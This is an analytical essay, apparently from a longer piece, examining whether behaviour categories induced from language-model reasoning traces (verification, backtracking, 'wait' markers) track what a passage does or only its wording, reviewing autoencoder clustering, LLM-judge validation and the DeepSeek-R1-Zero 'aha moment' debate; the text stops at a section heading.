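# Do induced reasoning-behaviour categories track what a model does, or the words it uses?

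## Reasoning traces, behaviour categories and what "function" can mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 showed what such models could do, but OpenAI hid its working. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first highly capable reasoning model whose working anyone could read. Some passages in that text calculate, some plan, and some seem to go back over earlier steps, often after a word such as "wait" or "hmm". Researchers label these passages as behaviours, count them, and draw conclusions about what a model does and what it learned in training. Those conclusions depend on the labels reflecting what each passage does. If the labels instead follow words such as "wait", the counts measure vocabulary rather than reasoning.

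### Traces and the training behind them

A model's trace is the text it writes between receiving a problem and giving its final answer. If the model can use tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, the trace also includes the calls and their results. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes a short trace in full. The problem is to find how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. DeepSeek-R1 restated the question, halved 2, added the result to 2 and got 3. It then wrote "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here", reread the phrase "half that much", and repeated the sum. After writing "hold on", it raised the possibility that the half referred to something else, rejected that reading because the sentence did not support it, and answered 3.

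To label a trace, a researcher divides it into segments, usually sentences or paragraphs, and assigns each one a category. The labeller is often an LLM judge, a second language model given a prompt that describes the categories. Segment size matters because a long segment can have several roles. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences because paragraphs are more likely to combine separate steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence when two of its clauses have different roles, as when the first half states a value for x and the second half announces a double-check.

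Several kinds of training can produce a reasoning model, and all of them start from a base model. Pretraining produces the base model by teaching a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Some developers add a stage called mid-training, on more selective data, before they consider the base model finished. Developers can then fine-tune the base model on traces that another model wrote, apply reinforcement learning (RL), or do both. In outcome RL, the model trains on solutions it has sampled itself, and the reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the model checks its work or changes course. Zero-RL applies outcome RL directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example traces. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, although its reward also covered the format of the output. Its developers reported an "aha moment"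 at which the model began to reconsider what it had already written.

### Categories fixed in advance and induced categories

Some researchers choose their categories before reading any traces. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, name four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (proposing an intermediate target) and backward chaining (working from the desired result towards what it requires). Bogdan and colleagues adopted a longer set of eight, including plan generation, active computation, uncertainty management and self-checking. An advantage of a fixed set is that its definitions don't depend on the traces, so people can argue about whether a given segment meets them. A disadvantage is that behaviours missing from the list get no label of their own.

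Induced categories come from the traces. Marjanović and colleagues read R1's output by hand and derived four stages: a definition of the problem, a first long cycle that yields an interim answer, "reconstruction" cycles that reconsider it, and a final decision. Software can also derive categories by grouping similar segments, or a language model can propose them. Induction can reveal patterns that no one anticipated, but segments can be similar for many reasons. Sentences that open with "wait" share wording whether or not they serve the same function, and a researcher who calls such a group "verification" may have named a function when the sentences share only an opening word. Fixed categories have the same problem, since a judge with a sound definition in its prompt can still classify segments by their wording.

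### Three senses of function

A marker is a word or phrase that a researcher treats as a sign of a behaviour. Researchers have no agreed list of markers. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, include "but", "however" and "actually" alongside "wait" and "hmm". The keyword list in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) puts "wait" under reflection and "alternatively" under backtracking. Lee and colleagues warn their annotators that "wait" can simply introduce a fact. They count a segment as a reflection, in their narrow sense of a comment on earlier steps, only if the solution remains logically complete without it.

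The function of a segment is what it does in the reasoning, and the literature uses this idea in at least three senses. The *textual role* is the part the segment plays in the argument as a reader would understand it. A *revision* is an observable change after the segment, such as a dropped step, a new method or a new answer. The *effect on the outcome* is how much the segment changes the probability of a given final answer.

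An invented trace shows how these can differ. The model has to work out the total price of five tickets at 18 euros each, with a single booking fee of 4 euros for the whole order.

1. Five tickets cost 5 × 18 = 90 euros.
2. Dividing back, 90 ÷ 5 = 18, which is the price of one ticket.
3. It is simpler to work per person: the fee comes to 0.80 euros each, so each person pays 18.80.
4. 5 × 18.80 = 94 euros.

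Segment 2 has the textual role of verification, but it leads to no revision because the figure of 90 was right. Segment 3 does contain a revision, in which the trace drops the running total of 90 and starts again from the ticket price. This change of method probably does not affect the answer, since adding 4 to 90 would also have given 94.

That "probably" is open to measurement. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, supply the notation. Let *s* be the problem together with everything in the trace before a segment *a*. Let *V(s)* be the probability that the model, continuing from *s*, ends at a chosen answer, and let *Q(s, a)* be the same probability once *a* is in place. The effect of the segment is then

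*A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)*,

which Du and colleagues call its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. The chosen answer can be the correct one or whichever one the original trace reached. Nobody can read these probabilities off the text, so researchers estimate them by resampling, which means generating many continuations from the same point and counting where they end. If 49 of 50 continuations from just before segment 3 end at 94, and 49 of 50 from just after it do too, the estimated effect is zero.

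An effect can also occur without any revision. Suppose the trace had opened with the remark that the fee applies once per order, not once per ticket, and the remark had raised the share of continuations ending at 94 from 30 in 50 to 48 in 50. The advantage would be 0.36, although the remark changed nothing already written.

*V(s)* averages over everything the model might write next, including *a* itself. If the model would almost always write *a* at that point, as it might with a common behaviour, *Q* and *V* nearly coincide and the advantage is close to zero, even if later steps depend heavily on *a*. Bogdan and colleagues deal with this by comparing continuations that contain the sentence with those in which the model wrote a sentence of different meaning in its place, and measuring how far the two distributions of final answers diverge. "Effect on the outcome" can therefore mean more than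 one thing, and a routine check can have a low advantage but a high divergence.

### Verification and backtracking without phrases

Reflection covers verification, backtracking and reconsideration in general. To test whether labels for these behaviours follow function, we need definitions that don't refer to the words a model uses.

A segment is verification if it tests a result already in the trace in a way that could have shown the result to be wrong. Examples include substituting a solution back into its equation, deriving the same quantity by another route, and testing a general claim on a small case. The check does not have to find an error. Copying a result does not qualify, because it cannot reveal an error in that result. Lee and colleagues make this distinction by labelling restatement, which adds nothing new, separately from support, where the trace derives the same proposition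 independently. Expressing confidence or doubt does not qualify either. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) excludes statements of certainty or doubt unless they come with actual checking or reconsidering.

A segment is backtracking if, from that segment on, the trace stops relying on an earlier step, value or approach and continues from another point. The rubric in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) likewise requires a reversal of course and excludes merely proceeding to the next computation. Some moves look similar but should not count. A trace that finishes one case of a case analysis and starts the next has not abandoned anything. A proof by contradiction gives up its assumption, but that assumption was provisional from the start. Using a second method to confirm an answer is verification, because the first answer still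 stands.

Neither criterion can be applied to a sentence in isolation, because verification requires looking back at the earlier result and backtracking requires looking ahead to what the trace goes on to use. The annotation prompt in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* gives the judge a single step, so the judge has little except the wording to rely on. The same prompt defines backtracking as an explicit retraction or pivot, and the *Apriel-Reasoner* rubric also requires explicit abandonment, so neither definition covers a correction that the model makes without comment. The rubric in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses both function and wording. It defines backtracking as updating or abandoning an earlier hypothesis and changing direction, then lists the phrase "Wait, that's wrong" among the things that count.

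Even good criteria leave some cases hard to classify. When R1 wrote, about the robe, that 2 + 1 is indeed 3, it may have redone the sum or copied it. Only redoing the sum could have exposed an error, but with numbers this small the two look identical in the trace.

### Marker and function as separate questions

Because these criteria don't rely on particular phrases, we can check a stretch of text for the marker and for the function separately. The table shows combinations of the two, using invented attempts at 14 × 6 + 9.

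| | Function present | Function absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker present** | 14 × 6 = 74. Wait, 10 × 6 = 60 and 4 × 6 = 24, so it is 84. 84 + 9 = 93. | 14 × 6 = 84. Wait, let me check. 14 × 6 = 84. 84 + 9 = 93. |
| **Marker absent** | 14 × 6 = 74. 84 + 9 = 93. | 14 × 6 = 84. 84 + 9 = 93. |

A keyword search classifies the top left and bottom right cells correctly. In the top right cell, it counts a repeat of the previous line as a check. In the bottom left, it misses a correction because the trace replaces 74 with 84 without any marker. A check can also lack a marker, as "84 ÷ 6 = 14" would if it followed the multiplication.

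The silent cell is the hardest to interpret, and researchers describe it in different terms. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes implicit from explicit correction. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) plant errors in traces and let the model continue. They reserve "self-correction" for cases where the text acknowledges the inconsistency, and use "silent bypass" when the continuation carries on correctly as though the error were not there. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use "hidden self-correction" for a more extreme case, in which a planted 3 + 4 = 6 causes the trace to reach 20 dollars, but the model then gives the correct final answer of 18. The text alone is compatible with both "bypass", which implies that the model ignored the written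 step, and "correction", which implies that it detected the mistake.

Where a passage belongs in the table also depends on which sense of function defines the columns. The corrected multiplication in the top left cell is a revision under any reading, but the correction has no effect on the outcome if the model would have caught the slip a line later anyway. In a table with columns defined by effect on the outcome, the same text would then belong one cell to the right.

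### Why claims about training depend on the distinction

Two proportions summarise how closely markers match function. Suppose a base model produces 1,000 segments, 100 of which contain a marker. Of those 100, 40 check or revise something, as do 20 segments without a marker. The share of markers that accompany the function is then 40 in 100, and the share of functional segments that contain a marker is 40 in 60. Neither share can be calculated from the number of markers alone. Kou and colleagues define a version of each for revisions. Reliability is the probability that a revision follows within two sentences of a marker, and obligatoriness is the share of revisions that a marker opens.

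Now suppose that after reinforcement learning the model writes 300 markers per 1,000 segments, that 60 of them accompany real checks or revisions, and that the model no longer checks or revises silently. The marker count has tripled, but the number of segments containing a check or revision is still 60. The model now uses markers for work that the base model did silently, and the number of markers that accompany no such work has risen from 60 to 240. Someone who saw only the marker count could wrongly report that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reflect. They could also make the opposite error, because the count would stay flat if a model learned to check its results silently.

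A claim that training created a behaviour therefore needs a measure that means the same thing before and after training, and evidence that the starting model did not perform the behaviour, even silently. If the base model backtracks in 2 traces out of 100 and the trained model in 40, training has made backtracking far more common but has not created it. The claim also needs to specify which sense of function it uses. After training, a model could produce many segments that meet every criterion for verification but almost never change the answer. It would have acquired a new behaviour in the sense of textual role, but it might be no better at catching its own mistakes.

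## How categories are induced from traces, and where wording enters

Inducing a category means grouping similar segments and then naming the group after a behaviour. Wording can affect both steps.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of such a method in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built category lists for nine reasoning models. Four are DeepSeek's distilled models, fine-tuned on traces from R1. Four are Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, trained with zero-RL. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was fine-tuned on example traces and then trained with RL. Their larger aim was to find out what training adds to a base model. They later used the categories to steer base models, so those results depend on the lists.

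### From sentences to clusters

The models answered 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and their traces came to 430,122 sentences. A simple rule split the traces into sentences at each full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

While a language model processes text, every layer of the network computes an activation, a long list of numbers, for each token (a word or part of a word). Venhoff and colleagues took the activations at one layer and averaged them over the tokens in a sentence, which turned each sentence into a single vector *x*. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses each vector into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them:

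*z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))*

*x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec*

The autoencoder learns the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. The vector *z* has one entry for each latent, and each latent is a candidate category. TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Here *k* is 3, on the assumption that a sentence belongs to between one and three categories. With five latents, raw values of 0.2, 1.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.1 would become 0, 1.9, 0, 0.8 and 1.1. The autoencoder would then rebuild the sentence from the directions of the second, fourth and fifth latents, in those proportions. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction:

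*L = ‖x − x̂‖²*

Venhoff and colleagues tried autoencoders with 5 to 50 latents at six layers of each model, whereas autoencoders in interpretability research often have thousands. With so few latents, an autoencoder can represent only the broadest differences between sentences, which Venhoff and colleagues expect to be differences in reasoning rather than "incidental linguistic detail".

The loss does not enforce this, because a latent can reduce it by explaining variation from habits of either reasoning or phrasing. Suppose that opening with "wait" shifts a sentence's vector by a distance of 3, that revising an earlier step shifts it by 1, and that the two shifts point in unrelated directions. If 200 sentences open with "wait" and 100 revise something, a latent for the word removes about 200 × 3² = 1,800 units of squared error, and one for revision removes about 100 × 1² = 100. If the autoencoder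 had one latent to spare, training would assign it to the word. In real activations the distances might favour revision instead, but the paper does not measure them.

Averaging over a sentence's tokens gives markers such as "wait" more weight in short sentences. The top example of one published category is "Wait, but wait.", and markers supply most of that sentence's average. A "wait" at the start of a forty-token sentence directly contributes only a fortieth of the average.

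A sentence's activations reflect the text before it as well as its own words. A language model computes each activation from the current token and everything before it, so a "wait" that follows an arithmetic error can have a different activation from a "wait" that follows a correct sum. A keyword search cannot detect that difference. But the vector for a sentence cannot depend on what the model wrote next, so it can reflect a later revision only to the extent that the model's state already predicts one.

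The choice of layer may also matter. The published lists for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B come from layers 4 and 6, the earliest layers tried in each model. Early layers generally reflect the identity of individual words more than later layers. Both lists contain categories centred on "wait", but so do lists from deeper layers of larger models, so the use of early layers cannot be the whole explanation.

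### From clusters to named behaviours

To name a latent, Venhoff and colleagues showed OpenAI's o4-mini the 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. Including the random sentences is sensible because the strongest examples may be purer than is typical of the cluster.

The instructions to o4-mini are more of a problem. They start from the premise that the sentences are grouped together because they play a similar role in the reasoning, which is what is in doubt. A model that is told this and given 200 sentences with the same opening word will probably name a function. The instructions also tell o4-mini to look for "common linguistic patterns or structures" and to "mention specific phrases or words that are common in the examples". They ask for an abstract title and a specific description, so many published categories pair a functional title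 with a list of phrases.

| Model | Category | Phrases in its description | Top example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reevaluation Signals | "Wait, but", "But wait", "hold on" | "Wait, but wait." |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Self-Checking | "Wait", "Hold on", "Let me double-check" | "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Verifying Intermediate Results | "That seems right", "Wait, let me double-check" | "Hmm, that seems correct." |
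| QwQ-32B | Meta-Cognitive Check-ins | "Let me think", "Wait, let me confirm" | "Let me think." |

None of these top examples is verification by itself. "Hmm, that seems correct" expresses confidence, and the check itself, if there was one, is in another sentence and probably in another category. For example, in the list for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the category "Metacognitive Self-Prompts" covers "Let me double-check" but expressly excludes the calculation that follows. That calculation would fall under "Numeric Computation" like any other, so only the announcement of the check gets a label that suggests checking.

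None of the nine lists has a category for abandoning an approach, as one would expect from a method that works on single sentences. The four ORZ lists also have no category centred on "wait". The closest is ORZ-32B's "Evaluating Options", whose description mentions "However" and "But". The ORZ models may seldom write "wait", or they may seldom reconsider anything; the lists don't show which.

However, the word "wait" does not by itself determine which cluster a sentence falls into. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the top example of "Recalling Background Knowledge" is a sentence about bacterial cell walls that opens with "But wait". For QwQ-32B, the top example of "Recall of Standard Equations" states a formula for strain and then breaks off with "Wait, actually, the formula is:". This second example still fits poorly with the view that the categories capture function, because a passage that seems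 to correct a formula is grouped with recalled formulas.

For some categories, the distinction between wording and function hardly matters. A sentence that adds 44, 4 and 3 hours to get 51 hours is doing arithmetic, and its form is good evidence of that. The form of a single sentence is much weaker evidence of verification or backtracking. Even the name of an arithmetic category can overstate what its sentences do. In the ORZ-7B list, "Performing Calculation Steps" is described as covering sentences that carry out operations, but its top example, "Now, perform the multiplication:", only introduces one.

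Naming may also have introduced a fixed scheme. The prompt has an optional slot for five example categories, which are probably the five things that many of the descriptions exclude: plans, assumptions, hypotheses, recalled definitions and expressions of uncertainty. The descriptions also set the boundaries that the judge later applies. Venhoff and colleagues argue that naming brings in no top-down assumptions because the autoencoder has already formed the groups, but this is true only of the groups, not of those boundaries.

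### What the validation numbers measure

Venhoff and colleagues scored every candidate list in three ways, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For consistency, the judge reads a category's title and description and selects the sentences in a mixed sample that belong to it. The score is *F1 = 2PR/(P + R)*, where precision *P* is the share of selected sentences that come from the cluster, and recall *R* is the share of the cluster's sentences that are selected. For completeness, the judge rates from 0 to 10 how well a sentence fits its assigned category. For independence, it rates how similar each pair of descriptions is, and the score is the share of pairs rated below half the scale. Venhoff and colleagues used the average of the three scores to guide their choice of layer and number of latents.

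The consistency prompt tells the judge to focus on what a sentence does rather than its "surface-level topic", but topic is different from wording. A judge can ignore whether a sentence is about chemistry or law and still rely on the word "wait", especially when the description lists "wait" as typical. The judge also sees sentences without the surrounding trace, so it cannot tell whether a sentence tested or replaced an earlier result. A high consistency score means that a reader can use the description to recognise members of the cluster. Choosing lists by this score may favour lexical categories, because a distinctive phrase is easy to recognise in a single sentence, while a correction made without one is almost impossible to recognise.

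To test stability, they trained an autoencoder with 15 latents on ORZ-7B five times, with different random seeds. They paired up the latents of every two runs and counted a pair as matched if its cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, exceeded 0.7. On average 93.3% of latents matched, ranging from 80% to 100% across the ten comparisons. For large autoencoders, the figure is about 30%. This is good evidence that the clusters reflect something in the activations rather than an accident of training, but it doesn't show what they reflect. A purely lexical cluster should also be very stable, because the word "wait" occurs in the same sentences whatever the seed.

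The 0.7 threshold may also be too low to show that latents correspond. Elsewhere in the paper, Venhoff and colleagues explain that they stopped using cosine similarity to measure independence because nearly all the latents within an autoencoder had similarities close to 1.0 with one another. If that were also true of this autoencoder, latents that don't correspond would exceed 0.7. It may not be true here, since the matched pairs average only 0.886, but the paper doesn't report the figure for unmatched pairs that would settle the question.

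One human labeller wrote a title and description for each of 15 ORZ-7B categories without seeing o4-mini's versions. Eight matched exactly, six matched partly and one did not match. In the partial matches, the labeller tended to describe content, while o4-mini tended to describe a mechanism. For example, the labeller wrote "Calculate physical properties" where o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues conclude that o4-mini found the higher-level function. It is equally possible that the sentences belong together because of their content, and that o4-mini described a function because it was instructed to. The labeller and o4-mini agreed exactly on eight categories, but they would also agree if the sentences in a category shared only a phrase.

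Human agreement with the three judges was between 0.45 and 0.52. Depending on the task, the figure is either a correlation or Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. For a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that the person and the judge differ on one item in four. Kappa rose to 0.80 on "well-defined" categories, but the paper does not name them. If they are the ones with characteristic phrases, we would expect high agreement. Such agreement can show that a judge is a reasonable substitute for a person on the same task, but not that the task tests function.

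The ten categories published for ORZ-7B come from a different layer than the fifteen used in these checks, and none of the ten centres on "wait". The stability test and the human labelling may therefore not have included the kind of category whose function is most in doubt.

### A consistent cluster that is mostly vocabulary

Suppose an autoencoder produces a cluster of 200 sentences that all begin with "Wait", and no sentence outside the cluster begins that way. Reading the traces shows that 40 of the 200 revise an earlier step. The other 160 repeat a result, express doubt or continue the reasoning. The naming model labels the cluster "Revising Earlier Steps" and adds to the description that its sentences typically begin with "Wait".

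The judge then receives 50 sentences from the cluster and 50 from elsewhere. It accepts the first 50 and rejects the rest, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1. Completeness will be high for the same reason, and independence will be high as long as no other category has a similar description. The cluster will appear again if the clustering is rerun with a new random seed, and a human labeller will probably write something about second thoughts.

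If the traces contain another 60 revisions in sentences without "Wait", the category's precision as a detector of revision is 40/200 = 0.2, its recall is 40/100 = 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.27. The perfect consistency score is compatible with these results because it is measured against cluster membership, not revision.

A judge that could identify which sentences revise something would expose the problem, because it would accept only about 10 of the 50 sentences from the cluster. If none of the 50 outside sentences revised anything, precision would still be 1, but recall would fall to about 0.2 and F1 to about 0.33.

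### Categories from contrasting two models

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, have a language model propose categories from the text of traces rather than from activations. Their annotator, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compares two models' traces on the same question and describes how they differ. It then marks these features in further traces, and a logistic classifier learns to predict from the marks which model wrote each trace. Whenever the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the annotator proposes more features. The process stops when the list has not changed for 20 rounds or the number of samples reaches a fixed limit.

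Codenames such as "Omelet" keep the annotator from relying on what it knows about a model. But the prompt includes the four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues fixed in advance as examples, while telling the annotator not to limit itself to them. The annotator must also give an example of each new feature, which can be a direct quotation, so a phrase can become part of a category's definition here too.

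The more important difference from the autoencoder is that a feature stays on the list because it helps to tell two models apart. A verbal habit can do that as well as a habit of reasoning can. A behaviour that both models perform equally often may get no category. Chen and colleagues accept that their lists need not be complete.

The features distinguished models that differed substantially in size, family or specialism with 80 to 100% accuracy. They therefore carry information about which model wrote a trace, but they could still be stylistic. Some are hard to reduce to a stock phrase. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose reasoning training was only on code, wrote a Python function for 20% of the problems in a mathematics set. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning on only 2%, and only where the question itself contained code. Other features need careful interpretation. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly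 checked that its answer had the required format, which is a kind of checking but could not have revealed that the answer was wrong.

Five runs on one pair of models, each with a different seed, produced 93 features. Chen and colleagues grouped these into 17 themes by the similarity of their names and definitions, and 11 of the themes appeared in at least four runs. So the annotator tends to describe the same two models in the same terms. But the comparison covers only names and definitions, so the annotator could define a feature the same way in two runs and still apply it to different sentences.

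One of their experiments does reduce the role of the original wording. Smaller Qwen3 models summarised their own traces, edited the summaries to include more of the features associated with correct answers and fewer of those associated with wrong ones, and expanded the result into a full trace. For three of the four models, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions rose by 3.3 to 5.7%. Summarising would have removed most of the original phrasing, so the gain is unlikely to depend on it. But the edits changed several features together and may also have changed the substance of the argument, so the result does not validate any single category.

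### Activations at the end of a step

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Texas at Austin also trained a sparse autoencoder, but on different vectors. They split the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into steps at line breaks and used the activation at the line-break token alone. Their autoencoder had 2,048 latents and, instead of a fixed *k*, a penalty on the number of active ones:

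*L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖z‖₀*

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is its reconstruction, and *‖z‖₀* counts the non-zero entries of *z*.

The team had GPT-5 label every step as reflection, backtracking or other, then found the latents that were most active for each label, rather than naming latents one by one. The directions therefore come from the data, but the team chose the behaviours beforehand. GPT-5's labels matched a keyword list on more than 85% of steps, so it may have relied on wording. If it did, the latents for "reflection" were also selected partly by wording.

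Using the line-break token keeps the marker itself out of the vector, which avoids the problem with averaging short sentences. But a language model uses its activation at one token to predict the next, and the token after a line break is the first word of a new step. The team's main results come from the last layer, which feeds directly into that prediction, so a latent there could represent a high probability that the next word is "wait" just as well as it could represent reflection. When the team pushed activations along a direction they associate with confidence, fewer steps began with "Wait" and more began with numbers, which fits either interpretation.

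They also prove a theorem about what the autoencoder can recover. It assumes that every activation has the form *h = Wa + ε*, where the columns of *W* are the true behaviour directions, *a* has only a few non-zero entries and *ε* is bounded noise. If the directions differ enough from one another and the non-zero entries are large enough, training recovers *W* up to the order and scale of its columns. The proof does not use the assumption that the columns are behaviours, so it would also hold if each column stood for an opening word.

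In this model, later layers generally separated the labelled steps better than early ones. Venhoff and colleagues took their list for the same model from layer 4 of 28. This gives some reason to prefer their lists from deeper layers, though the comparison is imperfect because the vectors differ and the labels may themselves partly reflect wording.

### When fixed categories come with word lists

Wording can also influence categories that start from a theory. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, call their approach inductive, but seven of their eight categories come from Alan Schoenfeld's theory of how people solve mathematical problems. They added the eighth, for stating the answer. Their guidebook for annotators lists typical phrases under each category. They then compare the most frequent words in each category and treat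 the distinct vocabularies as a sign of real differences in behaviour. Part of that separation follows from the guidebook, which lists "maybe" under exploring and "calculate" under planning. Both words then turn up as characteristic of those categories.

The guidebook also puts bare interjections such as "Wait." and "Let me think." in their own category, Monitor. When content follows the marker, annotators must classify the sentence by that content, so a sentence that opens with "Wait" and then quotes the problem counts as reading. The annotating model also sees the preceding text. Induction methods could copy this approach, which stops a bare "wait" from counting as verification, although "Let me double-check" still appears among the signs of verifying.

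### Clustering without the markers

The most direct test would be to remove the markers before clustering. None of the three induction studies masked or paraphrased them first, and it may be that no published study has.

Leaving "wait" out of the average would not be enough with activations, because the activations of later tokens already depend on it. Researchers would have to delete or replace the word in the text, run the model over the edited trace and train the autoencoder on the new activations. If the 40 revisions in the invented cluster then stayed together while the 160 sentences that revise nothing scattered among arithmetic and restatement, that would suggest that the activations carry information about revision that the shared word had obscured. If all 200 scattered, the shared word had caused them to cluster. If all 200 stayed together, the cause could be an expression of doubt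 or some other phrase that remained after the edit.

The edits would need controls, because a trace without its "wait" is text the model might rarely produce, and the model's activations could change for reasons unrelated to reflection. Deleting equally common words that have no link to reflection would give a baseline for that effect. Paraphrasing keeps the text more natural than deletion does, but a paraphrase can preserve the tone of doubt or change what the sentence does in the reasoning.

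A simpler check needs no new activations. Venhoff and colleagues asked their human labeller to name each cluster from its sentences. A labeller who could see the surrounding trace could instead take a random sample of sentences from "Self-Checking" or "Reevaluation Signals" and judge whether each belongs to a passage that tests or changes an earlier result. None of the published scores measures the share of sentences that do.

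## Counts of marker words before, during and after reinforcement learning

Counting marker words avoids the problems of clustering and naming, since anyone can check whether a trace contains "wait". The dispute over whether outcome RL teaches a model to reflect has largely relied on such counts.

### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1-Zero on DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its traces grew steadily longer. The paper attributes part of the gain to reflection and the exploration of alternative solutions, which nobody had explicitly taught the model.

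Their best-known evidence is a passage from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides, isolated the remaining root, squared again and reached a quartic equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", returned to the original equation and squared both sides. This serves as a restart in the text, but the model repeats its earlier steps and then proposes squaring again, which leads to the same quartic. The published excerpt ends there, so it doesn't show whether the restart produced a new method or a different answer.

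Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, identify the aha moment with a sudden increase in the use of "wait" during reflections. Marjanović and colleagues also associate this kind of reconsideration with phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". DeepSeek's wider count covered ten words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to Kou and colleagues, who later reimplemented the measure, reflective words became several times more frequent and "wait" appeared abruptly. Some of the ten words, especially "but" and "however", are also common in text that contains no reflection.

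Kou and colleagues also point out that the original counts were not adjusted for the amount of text, and R1-Zero wrote far more than its base model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared the two models on 500 mathematics problems. Both correct and incorrect responses were on average eight times as long after training. A word used at a constant rate would therefore appear about eight times as often per response, so raw counts could rise several-fold without any increase in the rate.

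Gradual lengthening is a poorer explanation for a sudden surge in one word, but R1-Zero's responses also lengthened suddenly. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400, both length and accuracy jumped. Raw counts of almost any word would have risen then, so only a rate per token could show a change in how the model used "wait".

Some of the lengthening may be an artefact of the training algorithm, GRPO. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of responses and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In the form that Liu and colleagues analyse, it then divides each response's contribution by its length. A total penalty of 1 for a wrong response becomes 1/500 per token if the response has 500 tokens, but only 1/5,000 if it has 5,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this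 division and a second normalisation, a small Qwen2.5 model still improved, but its responses did not keep growing and its wrong answers were much shorter.

### Reflective phrases in base models

*There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a pilot study published in early 2025 by several members of the same team, suggested that open-source replications of R1-Zero might contain no aha moment because their base models already wrote reflective words. The pilot did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. Liu and colleagues tested it in March 2025.

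Liu and colleagues gave V3-Base and five smaller base models 500 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sampled eight responses per problem at each of ten temperatures. They searched the responses for 15 terms, including "recheck", "reconsider", "double-check" and "check again", but left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. They also had GPT-4o-mini classify the responses, and combined the two methods so that each could filter out the other's mistakes.

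Their examples show why they wanted both the keyword search and GPT-4o-mini. In one response, the model tries successive values of *k* to find a multiple of 23 and writes "increase *k* and check again". The keyword search counts this as reflection, although "again" refers to the next candidate. In another response, the model looks for the largest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. It rejects 496, moves to 492 and stops. GPT-4o-mini classifies this as reflection, but the model only works through a list and uses none of the keywords.

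Nearly all the base models, including V3-Base, reflected at least sometimes by the combined measure. In a response about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. This looks like reconsideration in the same sense as R1-Zero's famous passage. In another published example, V3-Base wrote "Aha! I can use this" about a trigonometric identity. This is weaker evidence of reflection, because V3-Base announced an idea without reconsidering anything.

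These results are strong evidence against the claim that RL created reflection from nothing. RL may still have made it more common, since Liu and colleagues found more reflection in R1-Zero than in V3-Base. But R1-Zero's responses were also much longer, which gave them more room for at least one reflective passage. Liu and colleagues also compared R1-Zero's reflective and non-reflective responses to the same question, and in nearly half of the cases the reflective ones were no more accurate.

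Guo and colleagues kept the aha moment in the *Nature* version six months later. They conclude there that reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during RL, and that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Liu and colleagues had argued something close to the second point.

### Rising counts as evidence of self-verification

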